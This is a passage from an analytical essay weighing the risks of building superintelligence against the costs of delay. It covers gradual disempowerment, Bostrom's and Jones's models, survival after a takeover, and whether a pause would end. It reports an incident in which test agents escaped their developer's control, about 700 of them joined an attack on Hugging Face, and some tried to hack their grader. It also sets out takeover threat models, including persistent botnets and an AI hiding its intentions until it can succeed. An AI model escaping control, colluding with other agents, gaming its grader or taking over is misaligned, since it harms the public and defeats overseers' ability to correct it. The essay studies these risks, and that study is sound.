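Dictatorships have so far been recoverable because they depended on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the most abhorrent past systems needed human participation, so people kept some influence and the systems fell if they failed to meet basic needs. A ruler with AI police and AI workers could do without that participation. Bostrom suggests that pervasive surveillance and drugs that act on the brain might make a regime impossible to overthrow. But he also argues that a stable pattern is more likely to be broken over a longer period, so a claim that a regime would last forever needs more support than a claim that it would last a century.

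Any regime would probably always have some chance of being overthrown, which makes it hard to say when a loss has become permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether "existential catastrophe" should refer to a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. Under a regime with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever falling, humanity would keep its potential but lose almost all of its expected value. Expected value seems the better measure for deciding whether to build AI, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery hardly improves the gamble.

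A loss of control to AI is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", but people could still find a path later. The Playbook therefore uses "strict" loss of control only for outcomes that nobody can contain, above all extinction, and calls the reversible kinds "bounded".

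There are practical reasons to expect an early loss of control to be limited. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes are as bad as extinction and stresses that humanity is diverse and resilient. He wants researchers to study how people could sabotage the energy and component supplies that AI agents depend on. A rogue system that needs human technicians and power stations is vulnerable, but that protection would disappear if AI systems ran and defended their own mines, factories and generators. So whether a takeover could be permanent depends heavily on how much of the physical economy AI operates when it happens. What life would be like for people under a permanent takeover, and whether they would find any value in it, are separate questions.

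Gradual disempowerment belongs in the second part of the sum because it can happen without a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people fairly well because people do the work and spend the wages. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and payments for labour have made up about 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, the economy depends less on people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to citizens who want it to step in, and companies grown rich on AI could spend money to influence politics and culture.

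The process could look like prosperity for a long time. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

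*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If progress stalled while some essential jobs still needed people, those people would keep their bargaining power. Early disempowerment also looks reversible by ordinary means, since voters could get AI profits taxed and redistributed while politicians still need their votes. The argument for disempowerment is persuasive about why recovery would get steadily harder, but weaker on whether it would ever become impossible, and nobody can say in advance when it would be too late.

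### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported on the investigations that followed in August. METR, one of the outside groups that investigated, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. According to Amodei, the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance.

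The incident was an alarming loss of control, but people could repair the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff closed the route the intruders had used to run their code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Even if the intruders kept the old credentials, they could no longer use them. Amodei notes that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage.

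In September he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is less than 1% of the world's annual output. People would have to disconnect, wipe and rebuild machines on a vast scale, and some might die if hospitals or power grids failed. Humanity would recover as long as people still controlled the electricity and the factories and could clean machines faster than the agents retook them. Otherwise, the botnet would amount to the takeover in the table.

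### Learning from failures

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this method is useless against existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Taleb and colleagues add that a record without disasters proves little, since evidence of ruin always comes too late to prevent it. For example, economic data looked so stable from the 1980s that people spoke of a "great moderation" before the crash of 2008.

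One reply is that the first failure need not be the fatal one, and trial and error can work as long as every error is small enough to survive. Bostrom himself accepts that small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, though he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that safety could come only from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and that humanity had come through similar tests before (quoted in Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, 2024). Even Taleb and colleagues favour small changes, tested in real conditions, for complex systems.

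AI developers have had such errors to learn from. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. But weak systems may not fail in the same ways as strong ones. A system with a real chance of taking over would have good reason to hide its intentions until it could succeed, so it might produce no small failures. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

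People can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The researchers published their work openly, which showed others both that the danger was real and how to reproduce it. According to Nielsen, later work made the virus almost perfectly lethal even to vaccinated mice.

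The speed of repair also matters. Hugging Face closed its security hole within weeks, but it takes much longer to find out why hundreds of agents joined an attack nobody had asked for, and to train later models not to do the same. Developers may have only months before a far larger failure.

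## Whether every benefit would be lost

The break-even rule simplifies by giving AI's benefits a value of zero after an irrecoverable catastrophe. Zero could be too low, because people might enjoy some of the benefits before the catastrophe, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions) might spare some people, or the AI systems that replaced humanity might build something worthwhile. It could also be too high, because some outcomes might be worse than extinction.

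One extra number, s, covers all of these cases. It is the share of the benefit that remains after a catastrophe, which is 0 in the simple rule and negative if the outcome is worse than extinction. The largest loss worth accepting for a delay is the simple rule's figure multiplied by (1 − s). Under the simple rule, a delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 5% is worth losing up to 5.3% of the benefit. That limit falls to 2.6% if half the benefit remains (s = 0.5) and rises to 10.5% if s is −1.

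### Benefits enjoyed first

A civilisation that grew rich for ten years and then died out would have gained something from AI. Measuring that gain requires a way to compare extra income with extra years of life. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), uses a standard one. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption.

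On those figures, ten years of growth at 10% instead of the usual 2% would be worth about eight extra months of life at today's living standard. That is the most generous case, and if extra income loses its value faster, the gain is under six months. Extinction at the end of the decade would take decades of life from the average person, so the growth beforehand would offset little of the loss.

Medicine could matter more, since a patient cured in 2030 would have gained ten years by 2040. But if the AI that found the cure was weaker than superintelligence, people could keep using it during a pause, so its benefits would appear on both sides of the comparison. The only benefits that count here are those that require the dangerous system and arrive before the catastrophe. A sudden takeover soon after release would leave almost none. Gradual disempowerment might leave many, because it could follow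 decades of prosperity. Someone who is 70 today might live out a long life without noticing the loss of control, while a child might not, so s could be large for the 70-year-old and small for the child.

### What the gamble is worth

Jones leaves the interval before a catastrophe out of his own models. He gives death a value of zero, as in the simple rule, and asks how much risk the benefits would still justify. In his first model, a planner who cares about everyone equally decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and risk come at once, and if humanity survives, people enjoy the higher consumption forever.

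Each further year of running the AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. If a year of life is worth v years' consumption, the planner should continue while 1% × v is less than 10%, that is, until v reaches 10. Today v is 6, and it rises as people get richer, because extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At a yearly risk of 2%, the limit would be 5, so the planner would never switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and the answer is very sensitive to them.

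It also depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, a rise of 57% is enough, and the planner stops after four and a half years at a total risk of 4%. Well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2, and on Jones's figures even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is now.

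Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, a country with American consumption would refuse the AI, but one with half as much would run it until its consumption reached about 86% of the American level. The two countries could not choose separately, because extinction would kill everyone in both.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that people face when they adopt AI, and he adds medical progress. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it. "Deaths halved" means that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

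| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, making AI's economic benefits infinite barely raises the acceptable risk, whereas halving the death rate raises it to more than a quarter. This is because the value of longer life doesn't reach a ceiling as the value of extra income does. A developer's case for taking a serious risk is therefore stronger if it rests on medicine, since growth alone would justify a risk of only a few per cent unless γ is close to 1.

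Caring more about the future sharpens this contrast. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical progress, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The 91% depends partly on a constant birth rate, which means that longer lives make the population grow faster permanently. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

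These limits are the same as the earlier threshold for a choice between now and never, B / (W + B), and Jones adds a way to estimate B. The limits do not apply directly when people can wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work can lower the risk no further, and to do his calculation then. So his model does not refute the premise about lost benefits, and mainly undermines the strong reading.

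### If some people survived

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it now therefore gives a higher average life expectancy than never building it, as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. He adds that the tolerable risk of misalignment could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

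Even if a takeover were certain, sparing 3% of people would be enough by this calculation, since 3% of 1,400 years is an average of 42 years per person. But this holds only if the AI also shares the medicine that would let survivors live 1,400 years, which is a lot to expect of a system that has just seized power. If it left them with ordinary lifespans, a certain takeover could only lower the average.

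How many people would survive an AI takeover is very uncertain. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives perhaps the most explicit estimate. Redwood, a research group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. The main threat in its account is industrial expansion. AI systems building as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, killing people as a by-product.

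However, Redwood estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even slight concern for humans might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. It might have picked up that concern in training, or it might expect to deal with others, such as aliens, who would reward it for sparing people. Redwood thinks there is about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient. The motive would not protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AI win.

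In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI killing everyone is "overwhelmingly more likely". They compare the hope of survival to drinking poison because a brilliant doctor might save you and leave you paralysed from the neck down. Other researchers who take the danger seriously are less sure. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, wrote in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* that the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover is closer to 50% than to 99%. The disagreement is largely about whether training would leave any concern for people, and nobody can yet test that on a system able to take over. One reader who accepted Redwood's general approach put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%.

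*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence that kept humanity alive could look after it extremely well, but within a small and permanently fixed share of the available resources. If half the people alive now survived on these terms and received all the medicine, s would be about 0.5 on a person-affecting view, and a delay would be worth half as much as the simple rule suggests. That is close to the best case. On an impersonal view s would be much lower, because the AI would keep nearly everything that future people might have used. Redwood Research also expects the future to be much worse after a takeover, and doubts that its figures should change what anyone does.

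Partial survival raises a problem for Bostrom's simplest model too. If only average life expectancy counts, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living 1,400 years each. Few people would accept the second. But if future generations matter even slightly, the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have descendants. Jones notes that his model also treats the two cases alike, and that people who see extinction as a special case would set lower limits. Bostrom's simplest model shows when building AI raises average life expectancy, but this falls well short of showing that the risk is acceptable.

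### Whether AI successors would count

Matthew Barnett, who opposes a pause, argues that many advocates of delay have overlooked what would remain after an AI takeover. They usually rely on Bostrom's 2003 "astronomical waste" argument that even a small cut in existential risk outweighs a long delay, because the long-term future is so valuable. The argument applies to an asteroid strike that ends all complex life, but after a takeover the AI systems would still exist and might build a civilisation across the galaxy. A utilitarian who counts every mind's well-being equally cannot prefer humans simply because they are human. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species.

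Barnett does not think extinction would be acceptable, since it would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. But every generation dies and is replaced by another, and he doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse. He imagines a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred good years, after which humanity dies painlessly and conscious aliens take over. In the second, everyone alive gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new population of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, which suggests that they care more about individuals than about the species. The choice is weaker evidence about an AI takeover, which might not give anyone a good century first, and Barnett agrees that the case does not apply directly to AI.

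Yudkowsky and Soares quote stronger versions of this view in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed everyone and took over. When Elon Musk objected that machines would destroy humanity, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called him a "specieist".

Yudkowsky and Soares care about minds of every kind, so their disagreement with Barnett is mostly factual. They doubt that a superintelligence made in a rush would be conscious. Even if it were, they think it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds, and would use its power to stop others from arising. They expect it to leave galaxies as "empty and lifeless places". Barnett replies that several leading theories tie consciousness to a system's processing rather than its material,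 which makes conscious AI quite likely. He adds that future AI systems will learn from human data, so their values may not be so alien. He thinks nobody has good evidence either way, so we should suspend judgement, with no presumption in favour of delay.

An AI that took power by force would probably be a worse successor than one that people designed with care. People alive now want humanity to continue, and AI systems that nobody has built have no wishes to weigh against theirs. People who wait can also still create successors later, but they could not undo a takeover. Barnett replies that waiting makes it more likely that AI will serve human interests, which could lock in a less valuable future. That is possible, but people who keep control can still change their minds.

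On an impersonal view, s has to be extremely close to 1 before Barnett's argument favours speed. Suppose AI successors would produce 90% as much value as a future under human control. A delay that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would still be worth about 0.5% of the future's value. If the future lasts a billion years, that is equivalent to five million years, far longer than a 20-year pause. Barnett's argument therefore works only if successors would be, on average, about as good as humans or better.

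AI successors might match a future under human control, because that future might also fall well short of what is possible. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an illustration in which a future that avoids catastrophe is only 10% as good as it could be. AI successors would then need to reach only 10% to match it. But a real chance that they would not be conscious lowers the expected value of their future, and it would take a good chance of their doing far better than humans to make up for that.

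On a person-affecting view, s stays at 0 because the successors would not benefit anyone alive today. Barnett's objection then changes to the claim that delay deprives living people of cures, but this does not make a catastrophe any less of a loss to them.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

A takeover could also leave people alive in conditions worse than death. Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely but describes two ways it could happen. An AI might acquire a distorted preference about humans from its training and act on it in ways people would hate, or it might harm people to carry out a threat against some other power. Writers in the field call risks of suffering on an astronomical scale s-risks.

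Suppose such an outcome would be ten times as bad as AI's benefits are good. If it made up one catastrophe in a hundred and the rest were extinctions, the average s would be −0.1, and the largest loss worth accepting would rise only from 5.3% to 5.8%. If it made up one in ten, that loss would double to 10.5%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how bad such an outcome would be or how often a catastrophe would take this form. Assuming a bad enough outcome can make almost any delay seem worthwhile, so this point is persuasive only if the probability is more than a guess.

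The calculation also assumes that delay reduces the risk of such outcomes in proportion to the overall risk of catastrophe. An AI that is indifferent to people has no reason to keep them alive in misery, but one that has partly learned to care about them might. Incomplete safety research could therefore make extinction less likely and these outcomes more likely. For example, a delay might cut the risk of catastrophe from 10%, all of it extinction, to 5%. If one in ten of the remaining catastrophes were ten times as bad as the benefits are good, the delay would gain nothing, even if waiting itself did no harm.

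## What delay costs and whether it can be made up

People who argue for waiting assume that a delay postpones AI's benefits without destroying them. This is largely true for humanity as a whole, since a cure found in 2050 works as well as the same cure found in 2035, but it is false for anyone who dies in between. How much is lost by delaying therefore depends on whether the benefits are meant for humanity, including people not yet born, or for the people alive today.

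### The cost to the long-term future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) takes the impersonal view. Very advanced technology could sustain an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay prevents a vast number of possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that a utilitarian who counts all of those lives should care much more about safety than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

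He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A figure of this size follows if the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. Waiting ten million years would then give up a hundredth of the total value, the same amount gained by raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point. By the same reckoning, a 20-year pause would break even if it lowered the risk by about two-millionths of a percentage point, which is far too little to measure.

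According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase from the paper's title to mean the cost of extinction, whereas Bostrom used it to mean the cost of delay.

Something else would almost certainly destroy humanity within ten million years, so the estimate does not mean that anyone should wait that long. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the transition risk from superintelligence against the background risk of extinction from other causes. In its example, the transition risk falls by 10% a year while the background risk is 0.1% a year. It is then best to launch when the transition risk has fallen to just under 1%, which would take about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%.

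Many people alive now would die during even a 29-year wait. On the impersonal view, their deaths are a real loss but a small one compared with the trillions of lives that might follow, and people born in the meantime would enjoy the benefits in their place. Those who think that benefits to newcomers can't make up for what a person loses by dying before a cure arrives will want to do the calculation differently.

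### The people who would die during the wait

About 170,000 people die every day, a figure central to Bostrom's 2026 paper. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the people alive. If superintelligence would have saved them, a one-year delay permanently deprives them of the benefit. On a person-affecting view, the share of the benefit that remains after a delay (d in the break-even rule) therefore falls by about 0.75 percentage points for each year of delay.

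Slow clinical trials would barely change the number of deaths caused by delaying superintelligence. If cures took ten years to reach patients after superintelligence arrived, a one-year delay would still push the cures back by a year, and roughly another year's worth of people would die before they came.

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 10%, a one-year delay must lower it by about 0.7 percentage points to break even, a five-year delay by about 3.5 points, and a ten-year delay by about 7. A delay of more than about 14 years would not be worth it even if it removed the risk completely, because by then a tenth of the people alive today would have died. If the risk starts at 50%, a one-year delay must lower it by only about 0.4 points.

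This standard is much stricter than the one under the impersonal view, but safety research could still meet it. If a year of work lowered the risk from 10% to 8%, the gain would be about three times the loss from the delay.

They also assume that the benefit is so large that the years people would live without it barely matter in comparison. Suppose instead that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would add only 20. A delay that removed a 10% risk of catastrophe would then be worthwhile even if 30% of the people alive today died before it ended. That many deaths would take more than 30 years. So the case against a long wait depends on AI extending life by centuries, and cures for particular diseases are not enough to support it.

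### Surgery that can wait

Bostrom proposes his surgery analogy to replace the common comparison with Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette is safe, but a patient with advanced heart disease who declines a bypass operation still faces a small risk of death each day, and that risk adds up. The operation is far more dangerous than any single day without it, but success would bring many more years of good health. Bostrom adapts Yudkowsky and Soares's title to argue that everyone dies anyway if nobody builds superintelligence.

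His 97% threshold for building superintelligence now rather than never follows from the two life expectancies in his simplest model, 40 years without it and 1,400 with it. The second figure comes from a yearly death rate of about 0.07%, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it gives a higher life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

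which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result is the earlier threshold for "now or never", B / (W + B), where W is 40 years of ordinary life and B is the 1,360 years that AI would add. The threshold is not very sensitive to the quality of the extra years, since making them twice as good raises it only to 98.6%. It is much more sensitive to their number. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

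A patient with months to live may have no time to look for a better surgeon, but most of the people in this comparison have decades left. Bostrom's own analogy allows the patient to postpone the operation until a safer method is available, and he then models how long the patient should wait.

### The best time to launch

The timing model has four parameters. The yearly death rate before superintelligence is m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match 40 years of remaining life. The death rate after a successful launch is m₁, set at 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe if people launch today is p₀, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, so that after t years it is p₀ × e^(−rt). If the risk halves every year, r is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693.

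Waiting a little longer has one cost and two gains. A share m₀ of the population dies during each year of delay and misses the long life that a successful launch would have given them. In return, the risk of catastrophe falls, and everyone who survives the year gets another year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize. The best time to launch is when the cost has grown to match the gains. The remaining risk is then (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), and the wait that brings people to that point is

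t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately.

If the risk is 20% today and halves every year, the expression in brackets comes to about 5.9. Its logarithm is about 1.78, and dividing that by 0.693 gives a wait of about 2.6 years, with a launch at a risk of 3.4%. Waiting is worthwhile at first because the first year cuts the risk by ten points and the second by five, while about 2.5% of the population die and lose their chance each year. The third year would cut the risk by only 2.5 points, which roughly cancels the deaths.

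The table applies the formula, with Bostrom's death rates, to other starting points.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

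In the model, the acceptable risk at launch depends on how fast people can reduce the risk, not on how large it is today. A short wait is enough if safety work is very fast, but there is no point in waiting if it is very slow. The model therefore implies accepting a 50% chance of killing everyone when another decade of work would lower that chance only to about 45%.

This makes the 97% threshold a poor guide to action. Someone who thinks the risk is 90% now and will halve every year should prefer launching now to never launching, but should much prefer to wait almost five years and then launch. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that some of the calculations favour an immediate launch even when the risk is as high as 95%. In the basic model, this happens only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% of its current size each year, which is effectively no progress.

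How long to wait depends heavily on which moral view one takes. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 29 years in Binder's impersonal example but eight months in Bostrom's person-affecting model. Binder concludes more generally that people who care mainly about their own survival will take larger risks than would be best for humanity, because their own yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's chance of extinction.

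Bostrom sets m₀, the annual death rate, at 2.5%, which exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. He chooses it because a constant rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but real death rates start low and rise with age. The best launch date depends on how many people are dying around the time of launch, so 0.75% is much more accurate for a delay of a few years.

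At that rate, the wait in the main example grows from 2.6 years to about 4.4, and the risk at launch falls from 3.4% to just under 1%. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less once the ageing of today's population is included. On a person-affecting view, the model still implies that very long pauses are a mistake, but it justifies considerably longer ones than the paper's tables suggest.

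### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the future simply because it is further away. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year now. The 1,400 years shrink to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

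In the timing model, discounting adds the discount rate, ρ, to m₀ + r in the formula. When safety work is fast, this lengthens the 2.6-year wait by only about three weeks. When it is slow, the effect can be much larger. At a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% changes the recommendation from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Bostrom finds that discounting rarely leads to very long delays in the cases he examines, but this example shows that the recommendation can depend heavily on the discount rate, which is a matter of taste.

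If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, discounting can also favor an earlier launch, because impatient people want to reach that life sooner. This effect is limited. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that halves each year, even an infinitely good life afterwards would raise the acceptable risk at launch only from 3.2% to 7.4%, so someone facing a 20% risk should still wait about 17 months. The break-even rule gave a similar result, because a better future increases the loss from a catastrophe as well as from a delay.

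Risk aversion favours caution. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a formula in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, and bases the degree of risk aversion on health-economics studies. Under this formula, a person with 40 years left would refuse the flip if winning gave them 80 years, but accept it if winning gave them a little over 102. This risk aversion alone lowers the 97% threshold only to 93%, but adding a 3% discount rate lowers it to 35%.

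Those studies used questions about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to a gain of 1,400 years is a guess. People who would refuse the coin flip no matter how many years it offered have a limit below 50%, even if the formula gives a higher one. Bostrom finds that risk aversion makes an immediate launch best in fewer cases and lengthens most waits, but doesn't greatly change the overall pattern. That holds for the moderate levels of caution he tests, but a much more cautious person would wait until the risk was far lower.

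### Who pays for the wait

An average over the whole population hides large differences. An 85-year-old with about six years left has a yearly death rate of around 17%. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and halves every year, this person would do best, by the same formula, with a launch within three weeks. Someone with a yearly death rate of 0.1%, roughly that of a healthy 35-year-old in a rich country, would do best to wait almost nine years, until the risk had fallen to about 0.04%.

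Bostrom expects people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He calculates that the best launch date would probably come sooner if society gave extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarianism recommends. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

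The conclusion depends on who counts as worst off. On one view, someone who dies at 30 has lost far more than someone who dies at 85, because about 70 years is already a full life. That would give extra weight to the young, who would rather wait. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it today. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds of them would part with a month or less.

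That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that an extra century for an 85-year-old matters as much as reaching adulthood does for a child. Since a catastrophe would kill the child too, a rule that favours people who have had the least life would call for more caution than Bostrom's average does.

His models show which assumptions make a short or long wait sensible. He does not present any of these results as a policy, because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and a badly designed pause could do harm that the models leave out. He offers only a tentative suggestion, to move quickly at first and be ready to pause briefly near the end.

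### Other ways to save the dying

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that delaying superintelligence would not lose lives it could have saved, because superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". People with terminal illnesses gain nothing from a cure if the machine that discovers it also kills them. This answers the objection only if the catastrophe is very likely. At a 10% risk, superintelligence would save those people nine times out of ten, and a year's delay that lowered the risk by less than 0.7 percentage points would leave them worse off on average.

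Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that sick people have better options. Researchers can continue to develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, with help from narrow AI tools built for medicine. For patients who would still die too soon, they recommend brain preservation, which aims to store a person's brain after death until medicine can restore the person to life. They reason that an AI able to offer immortality could almost certainly revive someone from a well-preserved brain.

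Brain preservation matters to the argument because it could make some of the deaths recoverable. If half of those who died during a pause could later be revived, the best wait in the main example, with Bostrom's death rates, would lengthen from 2.6 years to about 3.6. But nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, and very few people sign up for the procedure. It is a reasonable gamble for someone who is dying anyway, and if it became common it could reduce the permanent loss of life from a pause, but at present it does little to offset the 62 million deaths a year.

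The prospect of a medical breakthrough could justify a longer wait for superintelligence, because people could expect to be alive when the wait ended. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, and it might be best to launch superintelligence only after decades of safety work.

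He gives no estimate of how likely this is, though it greatly affects his conclusion, because his models assume that without superintelligence people will keep dying at today's rates. He doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass through trials and then reach billions of people. This is also a problem for advocates of a pause, because the narrow tools they want to keep would face the same trials. Even so, a proposal that allows powerful medical AI does less harm to living people than one that stops most AI research, and any success such tools had would strengthen the case for waiting longer.

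### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström objects that Bostrom's models leave out most of what people care about. The models measure how long and how well people live, but people also want humanity to continue after they are gone. Bostrom does consider concern for others, and argues that its effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while they may want an earlier one for her sake. Häggström replies that this covers only people already alive, so his own concern for future generations is still left out.

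Häggström is right that the concern exists, and it does not require believing that possible people have claims on us. Someone who judges choices only by their effects on existing people could still hold that extinction harms those people by defeating one of their strongest wishes. It is hard to say how much this adds to the case for delay. Societies spend money on storing nuclear waste safely for centuries, but they spend far more on present needs and leave debts to their successors. A person who gives some weight to humanity's survival would choose a delay between the two extremes above, eight months and 29 years, and even a modest weight could add years when safety work is slow.

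Häggström also thinks Bostrom's limited scope gives him a "kind of deniability clause". If critics call the conclusion reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out the implications of one moral view and had left the impersonal analysis for later. The complaint is partly unfair, since the focus on existing people is stated in the paper's subtitle, and Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that safety takes priority on the impersonal view. But the surgery analogy is easy to quote without that qualification. Häggström separately objects that even correct calculations would not entitle anyone to impose the operation on the rest of the world without its consent.

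### Whether a pause would ever end

All these calculations assume that the delay would end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), wolajacy, a pseudonymous writer on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, argues that it probably would not. wolajacy thinks two forces drive AI forward. Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, acts over the long run, while growing investment acts quickly but depends on debt prices and market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum of investment and probably cause an AI winter, a period when funding and interest fall sharply. wolajacy believes that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk.

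The argument about investment is plausible, since investors who had lost a fortune to a government order would be slow to return. But it implies only a slow recovery, and it gives no reason to expect Moore's law to stop. AI research went through winters in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and investors came back when the technology improved. If computing kept getting cheaper during a pause, a later generation would need far less money to build the same system. Losing investors could therefore add years or decades to a delay, but it is hard to see how it could make the delay permanent.

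Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, takes nearly the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks there is little chance that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She compares worrying about a permanent halt to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She also suspects that people who worry about permanence trust their own generation's judgment too much and their successors' too little.

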